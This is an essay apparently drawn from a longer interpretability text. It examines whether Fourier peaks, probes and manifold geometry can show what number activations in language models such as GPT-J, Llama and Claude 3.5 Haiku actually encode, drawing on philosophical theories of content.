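Philosophers disagree about when two contents are the same. On one view, a content is a division of all possible cases into those that fit and those that don't. The last digit and the pair divide the cases identically, so on this view they are the same content. *Information and Content* instead requires a theory of content to distinguish even logically equivalent contents. It gives the example of someone who believes that the Morning Star is wet but doesn't believe that the Evening Star is, although both are Venus. Similarly, a child may know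 that 37 ends in 7 before learning what a remainder is.

The finer distinction is useful for the child because it explains which questions she can answer and which steps she can follow. We would need a similar reason to apply it to GPT-J, perhaps a difference in how its later layers use the circle. Without one, the coarser view is more plausible for the last digit and the pair, and choosing between them is only a matter of notation. The other candidates, such as size and parity, differ on any view.

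### What would count as a mistake?

Suppose a token other than 37 put GPT-J's activation at the point on the helix where 37 belongs. Whether this would be a mistake depends on what the point encodes.

| Token | The number itself | n mod 100 | Last digit | Parity and n mod 5 together | Parity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | mistake | mistake | correct | correct | correct |
| 39 | mistake | mistake | mistake | mistake | correct |
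| 42 | mistake | mistake | mistake | mistake | mistake |
| 137 | mistake | correct | correct | correct | correct |

If the helix encoded only parity, putting 47 in the place of 37 would not be a mistake. The columns for the last digit and the pair are identical, and adding more tokens would not change that.

A wrong answer wouldn't prove that the activation was at fault. If 47 landed on the point for 37 and GPT-J then completed "47 + 10 =" with 47, the natural explanation would be that the activation stood for 37 and the rest of the calculation went as usual. But if the point means "37 or 47", the mistake could be in the later layers, which should have allowed for both numbers. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the later layers normally do with that point.

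Probes don't help find mistakes of this kind. In a typical experiment, the researcher labels each activation with the number in the input. If 47 regularly landed on the point for 37, a probe trained on those labels would learn to associate the point with both numbers. It would do badly on both, and the researcher would probably report that it couldn't tell them apart. The labels record what caused each activation, so the method builds in the same assumption as the simplest causal theory.

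A standard of correctness could come from what a device is for. Fodor compares a voltmeter with a coin in his pocket. If the voltmeter's terminals are corroded and it reads zero, the reading is wrong, because people built the device to measure voltage. The coin's diameter changes slightly with both his body temperature and the air temperature. But the coin isn't for measuring either, so Fodor sees no grounds for saying that it represents one and that the other interferes.

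The helix is hard to place between these two examples. Nobody designed it to represent anything, since it emerged while GPT-J was learning to predict text. But the training rewarded good predictions, and the interventions indicate that GPT-J relies on the helix to add, so it isn't idle like the coin. Dretske's later work tried to derive a standard for what counts as a mistake from this kind of learning. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises it, an internal state acquires the function of indicating something when conditioning connects the state to behaviour because it indicates that thing. This allows for mistakes in principle, but the helix indicates size, parity and last digits all at once, so one would still have to say which of these the training rewarded it for indicating.

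### The problem in neural network research

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Fodor's problem to criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models come to resemble each other because they all increasingly approximate the same reality. The evidence for the proposal comes from checking whether two inputs that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in another, and repeating this over many pairs.

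Landau and Keren accept that this can show that two models organise information alike, but deny that it can show what either model represents, because a state can correlate with many things at once, including the causes of errors. They think one also needs to know what function the state serves in the model, how it contributes to success or failure at a task, and how its consumers (the later parts of the system) use it.

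Their argument concerns models in general, but it applies well to numbers. The similarity that Štefánik and colleagues found across families of models makes it unlikely that the number pattern is an accident of one model's training. But this similarity doesn't help us choose between readings of the pattern, because if two models have the same helix, "size", "last digit" and "parity" fit both equally well.

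Landau and Keren also cite a mathematical result that larger models have more chance correlations between activations and properties of the input, and suggest that this is a practical consequence of the disjunction problem. This part of their case is less convincing, because researchers can control for chance correlations, as the study behind the result did. The correlation between a position on the circle of period 10 and a last digit of 7 isn't due to chance, and the problem of what the position means would remain even with unlimited data and no noise.

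Williams and colleagues pose the problem by asking what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. They also report that in 2023 the philosopher Harding turned criteria from theories of content into advice on choosing probes and interventions. One method she criticised is iterative null space projection, which repeatedly trains linear probes for a property and removes the directions they use. Harding argues that a drop in the model's performance after this removal doesn't establish that the model used the property, because the method can't distinguish the hypothesised content from contents that accompany it.

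The helix illustrates her objection. Suppose a researcher removed the direction that separates odd from even numbers, which is the wave of period 2, and GPT-J got worse at addition. This might be because GPT-J uses parity. But an exact code for last digits also needs that wave, so removing it would damage that code even if no part of the model used parity on its own.

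## What do Fourier spectra and probes show about the encoded variable?

Most claims that a model tracks remainders or digits start from a Fourier spectrum or a probe, since both need only the activations. Fu and colleagues found that the two methods often disagree. A network's activations can have a strong Fourier peak at period 10 even when a simple probe can't recover last digits from them. But probes succeed for so many variables that researchers have used them to support several accounts of what number activations encode.

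### The two measurements

Fu and colleagues worked mostly with token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. They used the numbers 0 to 999 because the Llama 3 tokenizer gives each of them its own token. To get the power at each frequency, they took the Fourier transform of each embedding entry across these numbers and summed the squared magnitudes over all entries. A peak at period T means that the power at frequency 1/T is higher than at neighbouring frequencies.

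Their probe is a logistic regression that predicts n mod T. It computes one weighted sum of the embedding's entries for each possible remainder and picks the remainder with the highest score. They fitted it on nine tenths of the numbers and tested it on the rest, so memorising would not help. Guessing gets half the answers right at T=2 but only a tenth at T=10, so they reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

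κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

κ is 0% for a probe that guesses and 100% for one that is always right. At T=10, for example, a probe that is right 55% of the time has a κ of 50%.

A high κ means that the remainder classes are close to linearly separable, so weighted sums of the entries are enough to tell them apart.

### A peak is necessary but not sufficient

Fu and colleagues' Theorem 1 relates the spectrum to the probe through the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, ..., (T−1)/T. As with the ten last digits, this total measures the spread among the class averages. If it is zero, the class averages coincide and no linear probe can beat guessing. But however large it is, the best linear probe may still be barely better than guessing.

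The theorem applies to all these frequencies together, so a code with different units for parity and n mod 5 can separate last digits without a peak at period 10.

The first half of the theorem is worded a little too strongly. Suppose the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 5 are the single values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even and odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2. But a rule that labels negative values even and positive values odd is right about 0, 1, 2 and 3, four of the six numbers. A logistic regression fitted to these six points would learn nothing, because its best weights are zero when the class averages coincide. No linear rule can separate the classes perfectly when their averages coincide, so power at these frequencies is still necessary for linear separability.

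To prove the second half, Fu and colleagues constructed embeddings with a single entry,

e(n) = A·r + B·m,

where r is n mod T and m is the number of whole T's in n. For T=10, r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, so 37 has r = 7 and m = 3. A sets the distance between neighbouring last digits, and B sets the distance between one ten and the next. The table uses A = 1 and two values of B.

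| n | r | m | e(n) with B = 0.01 | e(n) with B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7.00 | 7 |
| 37 | 7 | 3 | 7.03 | 37 |
| 38 | 8 | 3 | 8.03 | 38 |
| 47 | 7 | 4 | 7.04 | 47 |

With B = 0.01, the numbers from 0 to 99 that end in 7 lie between 7.00 and 7.09, and those that end in 8 lie between 8.00 and 8.09, so nine cuts in the line sort all hundred numbers correctly by last digit.

With B = 10, e(n) is n. A linear probe for ten classes can cut a line into at most ten stretches, each with a single label. The last digits run from 0 to 9 ten times along this line, so the best possible probe gets 19 of the 100 numbers right. For the numbers 0 to 999, it gets 109 of 1,000 right.

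The power at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10, ..., 9/10 is still the same in both cases. The average embedding of the numbers with last digit r is r + 0.045 in the first case and r + 45 in the second. Changing B shifts all ten averages by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change.

This matters for the helix because the second case encodes only size. Anything that grows linearly with the number has some power at period 10, so power there is not in itself a sign of a code for last digits. This example wouldn't mislead someone looking for peaks, though, because the spectrum of a straight line falls smoothly, and the power at frequency 10/100 lies between the values at 9/100 and 11/100. Fu and colleagues also plot a case with a visible peak, using A = 5 and B = 31 for the numbers 0 to 999. The power at period 10 is about two and a half times that at the neighbouring frequencies,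 yet the best linear probe is right only about 11% of the time.

### The same peaks in four different sources

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained three language models on the same ten billion tokens of web text. One was a transformer. The other two were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. These were Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, and an LSTM, a much older one. The transformer and Gated DeltaNet have about 320 million parameters each, and the LSTM has 232 million. For a comparison that involved no model, they also used counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

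| Source | Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 | κ at T=2 | κ at T=10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | yes | chance | chance |
| Raw token frequencies | yes | chance | chance |

The LSTM even has more Fourier power at T=10 than the transformer. Its averages for the ten last digits are far apart, but numbers with the same last digit are also widely scattered, much more in some directions than in others. Fu and colleagues measured the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction, and it was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

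The peaks in the raw frequencies probably arise because people often write round numbers, since a signal that marks only multiples of 10 can produce them. The spectrum of the LSTM's embeddings closely resembles that of the raw frequencies, and Fu and colleagues suggest that these embeddings contain little information about numbers beyond how common they are.

Architecture seems to be the main cause of the gap, although the LSTM was also smaller than the other two models and was trained with a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). With the LSTM's optimizer, the transformer and Gated DeltaNet still reached κ of 72% and 70% at T=10. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, raised the LSTM's κ from chance to 85% at T=2 and 39% at T=10.

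A lookup table could still recover the last digit from the LSTM's thousand embeddings if they all differ. The linear probe's failure shows that the embeddings aren't arranged by last digit in a way that a linear rule could extend to new numbers.

### What the training text has to contain

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer architecture fixed and changed its training. In some runs they stopped the model from relating more than a few numbers to one another, or limited it to very short stretches of text. In others they replaced the numbers in each text with a sequence of numbers from other documents, or replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each number is.

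| Training condition | κ at T=10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Stretches of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0% |
| Stretches of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Numbers can't interact at all | 45.0% |
| Stretches of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number redrawn at random | chance |

All these models have nearly the same spectrum. Its peaks appear even when each number in the text is drawn at random and the model can learn only how often it occurs, so they are poor evidence that a model has learned anything about last digits. Remainders seem to become separable only with information from the contexts in which numbers occur, and no single kind of context provides all of it.

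The difference may also affect what a model can learn later. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on addition, the one first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one that had seen random numbers. The separable remainders may have helped, but the second model had also missed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone. For sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into groups of three digits, so the model has to produce each group of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000. These models had near-perfect κ for T=2, 5 and 10. Other models learned sums that never exceeded 999, where every number is a single token and nothing wraps around. Their κ stayed near chance, and their spectra varied with the optimizer and the random starting point. Fu and colleagues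 point out that such sums are the same modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111, so the training data fit both equally well, much as n and n mod 100 are equal for the numbers from 0 to 99.

In larger models, probes succeed for too many variables for their success to show which one is encoded. Across eight pretrained models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, probes for n mod T had κ above 98% for T=2, 5 and 10. A probe for n mod 3 did no better than guessing in the small GPT-2, but in DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the eight, κ was at least 84% for every T from 2 to 10, including 84% for T=7 and 92% for T=9. If probe success were enough, we would have to say that DeepSeek-V3's number embeddings represent n mod 7, which hardly anyone has proposed, along with the other remainders.

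### Probes that support different variables

Researchers have used probes to argue for at least four accounts of number activations. The studies differ in which activations they used and what they trained the probe to predict.

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) provides evidence for the view that models encode a number's size. Zhu, Dai and Sui trained linear probes on Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, using addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. To keep the regression stable, they had the probes predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated very closely with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true number. More flexible probes (small neural networks) had no clear advantage over the linear ones.

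The correlation alone is weak evidence of a code for size, because a probe that used only a number's digit count could explain about 99% of the variation in its logarithm if the numbers of each length are spread evenly. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions fall into bands by length. By layer 10 they follow the individual values closely, which is better evidence of a code for size, though still an imprecise one.

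Levy and Geva argued against this account because a noisy code for size should mostly produce near misses, but when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong. They then trained a circular probe for each digit, which maps the activation to a point in a plane and reads the digit from the angle. They used 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 for training and the other 200 for testing. In base 10, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In base 5 the figures were 67% and 72%, and in other small bases they were below 20%. A single circular probe for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

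The high score in base 10 is good evidence that the digits are recoverable, but the comparison with the other codes is uneven. A number below 2,000 has at most four digits in base 10 and up to eleven in base 2, and one wrong digit counts as failure. Llama's 16% in base 2 is about what one would expect if each of eleven digits were right 85% of the time, so we can infer little from it about parity, the last digit. The test of the whole number has a similar problem, since a rough code for size would fail it too. On a circle with 2,000 positions, neighbours are 0.18 degrees apart, so an angle that is off by a tenth of a degree gives the wrong number. With ten positions, the angle can be off by almost 18 degrees.

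The most accurate probes are designed for activations that contain sine and cosine waves. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four probes on the embeddings of 0 to 999 in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. The probes were based on a straight line, a logarithm, binary digits, and a set of sines and cosines. Each number has only one embedding per model, so they tested the probes on numbers left out of training. The wave probe did best, and in most models it recovered the exact number almost every time. Štefánik and colleagues later extended this to activations inside the network and to numbers in ordinary sentences. Their wave probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases, but in the one model where they compared contexts, probes trained only on arithmetic prompts worked poorly on ordinary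 text.

Kadlčík and colleagues take their result to contradict the claim that models encode numbers linearly. Their wave probe does recover exact values that a straight-line probe misses, but it outputs one of a thousand number labels, and it would give the same label whether the model used the number's size, its digits or something else. A poor score isn't decisive either. The wave probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern, yet this model got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

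In a fourth account, size and parity have separate directions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, collected activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences such as "The set of odd numbers includes three". In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, they fitted one direction to size and took another from the difference between the average activations for odd and even numbers. These directions were nearly perpendicular, at 88.8 degrees apart. The direction for primes versus composites was only 68.8 degrees from the size direction.

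Simple arithmetic predicts much of this. From 1 to 9, the odd numbers and the even numbers both average 5, so the difference between their averages has no component due to size. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so the difference between those averages partly reflects size. The near right angle therefore reveals little about how Qwen2.5-Math organises numbers. The sentences also name the property before the number, so some of the separation between odd and even may come from the word "odd" or "even" earlier in the sentence.

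### Why all of these probes can succeed

All these probes can succeed on the same helix activation for 37, even if it is a little off its ideal position. Suppose the linear component is at 34 and the circle of period 10 is 10 degrees out. A linear probe for size gives 34, which is wrong by more than 1% but close enough for a high correlation over many numbers. A circular probe for the last digit gives 7, because the neighbouring digits are 36 degrees away. A probe that combines the two gives exactly 37, the nearest number to 34 that ends in 7. A parity probe gives "odd" from the component of period 2.

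Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested 108 quantities related to two-digit addition and multiplication, such as operands, carries and parity, at five layers in each of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. In 89% of the 1,620 combinations of quantity, model and layer, the average activations for different values of the quantity differed by more than expected by chance. The directions used by most pairs of quantities also overlapped more than random directions would.

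Much of this overlap follows from the arithmetic. In 23 × 17, the product of the last digits is 21, which determines both the answer's last digit, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe trained on the answer's last digit could therefore succeed by detecting the product instead. This is why Kumar and colleagues went on to remove related quantities from the activations before attributing a shape to any one of them.

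### What controls on probes add

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity.

They tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have done almost as well on the real labels by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the random labels to 80.6% and barely changed its score on the real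 ones.

Probes could learn the random labels because the same words occurred in the training and test sentences. Memorisation can't help in this way in number studies that test the probe on unseen numbers. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, their probes scored zero, which rules out a lookup table as the explanation of their results.

High selectivity doesn't help us choose between size, parity and the last digit, however. All three are regular functions of the number, and the helix's layout follows each of them, so a probe for any of them would beat its random control. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". For numbers, that is true only in the sense that the layout follows the property.

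Selectivity also depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task with random labels fell substantially when the probe was given the activations of a model with random parameters. The control score therefore doesn't measure only the probe's ability to memorise, because a word's label is easier to memorise when the activation makes the word easy to identify.

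Another common safeguard is to keep the probe simple. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that a probing method is easy to game if it ignores the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. On the plain number line from Fu and colleagues' construction, a linear probe can't recover last digits, but a more flexible probe could learn where each of the hundred numbers lies and so recover its last digit. Restricting the probe to linear rules therefore distinguishes a layout that follows the last digit from one that only makes it possible to work out.

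But the restriction builds in an assumption about the answer. As *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) notes, every type of probe assumes some structure, and a linear probe succeeds only if the relation it looks for is linear. Zhu and colleagues assumed a line, Levy and Geva a circle for each digit, and Kadlčík and colleagues a set of waves. *Arithmetic in the Wild* loosened one of these assumptions by training probes for every period from 1 to 150 on sums in Llama, and found clear fits at 2, 5, 10 and 20. A linear probe also may not be the right standard, since the later layers of a transformer can compute more than weighted sums.

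A control can help choose between candidate variables only if it represents one of them. For models that keep a count, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* first fitted a linear readout of the count as a control, then tested whether waves were easier to recover from the activations than from that readout. Over a short range, a slow enough wave is nearly a straight line, so a code for size can make a wave seem present. At the last point tested in each network, the wave of period 10 was recoverable in every model, but in only two was it easier to recover from the activations than from the control.

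The same study also examined the probes' wrong digits. Early in the networks, between 27% and 79% of readouts of the last digit were a neighbouring digit, as expected if the probe were using the number's approximate size. In the second half of the networks, these errors became less common and the probes recovered the last digit with 33% to 85% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with at most 22% for shuffled labels. This is reasonable evidence that the later activations carry more information about the last digit than a rough size would. The test couldn't distinguish the last digit from the pair of parity and n mod 5.

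## Does the shape of the curve say what it stands for?

Probes test whether a variable can be recovered from the activations, but most ignore the distances between activations. Those distances might help distinguish variables that sort numbers into the same groups. For example, the last digit of n and the pair of parity and n mod 5 give the same ten groups, but they suggest different neighbours. If the last digits form a cycle, the closest digits to 7 are 6 and 8. If a model represents parity and n mod 5 separately, 7 is closer to 2, which has the same remainder, and to 1 and 3, which are also odd and have neighbouring remainders, than to 6 or 8.

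One could therefore propose that a manifold encodes the variable whose structure it mirrors. Philosophers call theories of this kind structural. Robert Cummins argued in the 1990s that a representation stands for whatever shares its structure, as a map shares the layout of a city's streets. He also distinguished what a representation stands for from what a system applies it to. Someone who navigates Montreal with a map of Toronto makes a mistake, but the map still represents Toronto. In 2004, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie developed a version that suits neural networks, in which the relations among the states must match the relations among the things they represent, but no single state has to resemble what it represents. Others, such as Nicholas Shea, also require the system to use the match.

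### Distance along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, formalize this idea by treating a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For example, the distance between two years a and b of the twentieth century is |a − b|, while dates lie on a circle where 31 December is one day from 1 January.

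They make two assumptions. The first is that values and activations match one to one and continuously, so that nearby values have nearby activations and vice versa. A variable with two ends then appears as an open curve, and a cyclic variable appears as a loop. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their activations is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between the values, and decreases as d² grows. Cosine similarity measures how closely two activations point the same way and equals 1 when their directions are identical.

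Together these assumptions fix lengths along the manifold. If every activation has length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 − 2g(d²). Equal values have similarity 1, so g(0) = 1, and for small d the function is roughly 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is its slope at zero, a negative number. The straight-line distance is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up many short steps gives

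length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

The factor in front is the same everywhere on the curve, so it only sets the unit of measurement.

The points alone don't determine whether the curve encodes n or its logarithm. If we assume that similarity between activations reflects distance in the concept, the encoded variable must be the one whose equal steps have equal lengths on the curve. But every curve has some coordinate with this property, so finding one doesn't confirm the assumption.

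The answer also depends on which part of the activation one measures, since parity fails the one-to-one requirement on the whole helix and size fails it on the period-10 circle by itself. Modell and colleagues assume that each feature has its own subspace, and in their experiments they isolate that subspace by other methods before measuring distances.

### Is 99 next to 0?

The candidate variables for the helix predict different neighbours.

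| Candidate variable | Closest single digits to 7 | Is 99 next to 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Size, evenly spaced | 6 and 8 | no |
| Size, on a logarithmic scale | 8, then 6 | no |
| n mod 100, as a cycle | 6 and 8 | yes |
| Last digit, as a cycle | 6 and 8 | yes |
| Parity and n mod 5, kept apart | 1 and 3, or 2 | no |

On the fitted circle of period 100, 99 is only 3.6 degrees from 0, but this follows from choosing 100 as the period. Distances between whole activations are better evidence, and those that Kantamneni and Tegmark measured in GPT-J suggest that the two ends of the curve are far apart. This counts against the view that the whole activation encodes a place on a cycle of 100. It doesn't rule out n mod 100, since remainders can also lie along a line from 0 to 99, with 100 returning to the start.

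Distance along a helix is hard to measure. Modell and colleagues link each activation to its ten or so nearest neighbours and measure the shortest route through these links, but they warn that the route can take shortcuts, and a helix has many. Suppose its four circles all had radius 1 and the linear component were negligible. The distance from 7 to 8 would be 2.40, because every circle turns between them, but the distance from 7 to 17 would be only 0.62, because only the circle of period 100 turns. The route would then jump in steps of ten, and the resulting scale would match neither size nor the last digit. Such shortcuts are less likely in GPT-J, because its fitted columns grow with the period.

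### Are the numbers evenly spaced?

On an ideal helix, the distance between two points depends only on the difference between their numbers, so the formula makes consecutive numbers evenly spaced, at least from 0 to 99.

Modell and colleagues first tested whether the years 1900 to 1999 are evenly spaced along a curve in GPT-2 small. The years lay in almost perfect order along an open curve, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. The researchers then tried the scale log(2019 − year), because GPT-2 was released in 2019. Distance on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the curve. The step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long on this scale as the step from 1900 to 1901. Both scales put the years in the same order, so checking whether the curve is open or closed couldn't have shown which scale fits better. The logarithmic scale fits well, but the researchers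 chose it only after the even scale had failed.

For numbers, the most direct comparison is in Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026). Weber's law says that the smallest difference people notice between two quantities grows in proportion to the quantities, as expected if the mind spaces them logarithmically. Cacioli collected activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the distances between them with several predictions. With even spacing, 100 and 200 would be ten times as far apart as 10 and 20, but with logarithmic spacing the two distances would be equal.

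Logarithmic spacing fit the distances best in all 16 layers examined in each model. In the Llama layers where it fit most closely, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation, against 14% to 32% for even spacing. When Cacioli compared the logarithm with digit count, the logarithm explained 55% to 63% of the variation and digit count explained 8% to 15%.

Cacioli presents this as evidence that digit structure matters less than size, and takes it to address Levy and Geva's account. It addresses that account only weakly, because "digit count" here means how many digits a number has. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 are multiples of 10 (the exception is 15), so they share a last digit and one position on each of the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. The distances among these 16 numbers would be the same whether those circles were large or absent. Cacioli planned to look for leftover waves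 only if the smooth scales fitted badly, and they never did. The result is good evidence for compressed spacing over a wide range of numbers, but little evidence about whether the same activations also track the last digit.

Cacioli claims only that distances are compressed, since many smooth scales that squeeze large numbers together would produce similar results. There is also some doubt that the models use this layout. At layer 5, moving Llama's activations along a direction for size changed its answers to comparison questions about four times as much as moving them in random directions. The ratio was only 1.2 at layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. Even at layer 5, the average change was less than three percentage points. The test moved activations along one straight line, so it could have missed other ways that the later layers use size.

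### Waves for a variable that never repeats

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that waves can arise for a variable with two ends, as well as for the cyclic variable that a structural theory would naturally link to a circle.

Training word embeddings only on how often pairs of words occur near each other approximately reproduces a table whose entry for words i and j is log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)). Here P_ij is the probability that both words appear within a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word alone. The main directions of variation in the embeddings come from the strongest patterns in this table.

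If the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are, shifting every month by one place leaves the table unchanged. Its basic patterns must then be sine and cosine waves, because a shift only moves these along. Because December connects back to January, each wave completes a whole number of cycles in a year, and the slowest pair puts the months on a circle.

Historical years don't connect back in this way. Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two years falls exponentially with the gap between them, and prove that the components are still waves, but with a fractional number of cycles over the range. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the kind of looping figure an oscilloscope draws from two sine signals. They find these curves in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and similar shapes in large language models.

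If the association between two of the numbers 0 to 99 falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 50 steps between them, their formula gives waves with periods of about 155, 96 and 64 as the three strongest components. The first wave rises between the numbers 11 and 88, approximately, and looks much like a bent line, while the second has a period close to 100. A researcher who fitted a line plus a circle of period 100 would match these two components closely, even though the variable is just position on a line. The period of 100 in the helix formula is therefore poor evidence that a model treats numbers as a cycle of 100.

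The short periods need a different explanation. In this theory, waves with shorter periods are weaker, so an association that falls smoothly would not produce an isolated peak at period 10. Something in the text has to set tens apart, and the popularity of round numbers may be enough.

Karkada and colleagues also found that a linear probe can recover the year from a few of these waves, and that its error shrinks with more waves. The probe's success therefore doesn't imply that the embeddings contain a straight line.

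Their other main experiment gives structural theories some support. They deleted every association between two months from the table and trained embeddings on the rest, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. This happened because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of such words was enough to restore the circle. The shape therefore reflects a real variable, the time of year, that runs through much of the text. But these word embeddings have no later layers to use the circle, so anyone who thinks content requires use would have to say that the circle matches the structure of the calendar without representing it.

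### A rippled curve for character count

A similar question arises for a variable unrelated to numerals. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens rather than an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the line so far has 42, and the next word would be "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line.

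A linear probe recovers the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve in about six dimensions, which looks like a helix from some angles. As the gap between two counts grows, their activations go from similar to partly opposite, then become similar again.

Gurnee and colleagues trace these ripples to a shortage of dimensions, so the ripples don't mean that character counts repeat. Suppose a model needs 150 directions, each similar only to its neighbours. They fit easily in 150 dimensions, but squeezing them into five while keeping the pattern of similarities as intact as possible creates ripples. A simulation of points that attract their neighbours and repel all the others gave the same result. This effect might explain some slow waves in a number code. But the ripples depend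 on the number of points and dimensions, not on base 10, so it would be a coincidence if they had periods of exactly 2, 5 and 10.

The researchers could not tell from the curve's shape which variable it encoded. They first trained probes for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and made little progress. Besides character count, there are at least four other candidates: the line's total width, the characters remaining before the limit, the number of tokens since the line break, and the distance across the page.

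To separate the current character count from the characters remaining, the researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. At a single width, the two always add up to the same total, so one determines the other. Across many widths, the same count can occur with different numbers of characters remaining. The model has a different curve for each of the three quantities (count, characters remaining and line width). It stores the width mainly on the line-break tokens, compares it with the current count through several attention heads (components that move information between tokens), and writes the characters remaining to a separate two-dimensional subspace.

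Token count is harder to separate from character count, because the model's estimate starts from the number of tokens multiplied by an average length of about four characters. But the heads that build the count then adjust it for tokens that are longer or shorter than average, which would be unnecessary if they tracked only tokens. Whether the curve encodes distance across the page remains untested. In a font where every character has the same width, that distance is proportional to character count, and Gurnee and colleagues note that a model could in principle work with pixels when the font is different.

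Interventions support the interpretation that the curve encodes character count. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace damaged predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the activation that encodes a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, and so did changing the characters remaining.

The researchers also changed the model's prediction by inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text. In records of changes to computer code, these characters often mark a place from which a new count should start. The insertion disrupted the heads that normally look back to the last line break, and the model no longer favoured a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The researchers call this a visual illusion, a description that assumes the curve stands for the number of characters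 in the line. If it stood for "characters since the last line break or @@", the count would be correct and the later layers would be wrong to break lines by it. "Illusion" is the better description for ordinary prose, where later layers use the count to decide whether a word fits, but this is less clear for code.

A similar layout probably exists in other models. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes position features in open models and notes that their automatically generated labels often miss their role in counting.

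### Newman's objection

In all these cases, researchers already had a short list of sensible variables. Without one, a structure can be matched to almost anything. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that any collection with enough things in it has any structure you like, because one can always define suitable relations among them. Russell conceded the point.

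The objection applies directly to the helix. We can list the hundred number names in alphabetical order, pair each with a different one of the hundred activations, and define the "distance" between two places in the list as the distance between their paired activations. The manifold then matches the list perfectly. Assuming a continuous one-to-one match doesn't rule this out, because any two sets of separate points have such a match if they are the same size.

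The usual reply is that only relations the things already have should count, which excludes an invented distance between places in a list. This rules out most of the absurd candidates. But it doesn't rule out the main rivals, because differences in size, differences in logarithm and steps around a cycle of ten are all ordinary relations between numbers.

We also have to choose which relation among activations to use. Cosine similarity in the residual stream is one option, but a later layer may respond to another. Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions for a character count and the matching line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After one attention head applies its weights, the similarity between a count and a slightly larger width is close to 1. Which activations count as close therefore depends on which part of the model uses them.

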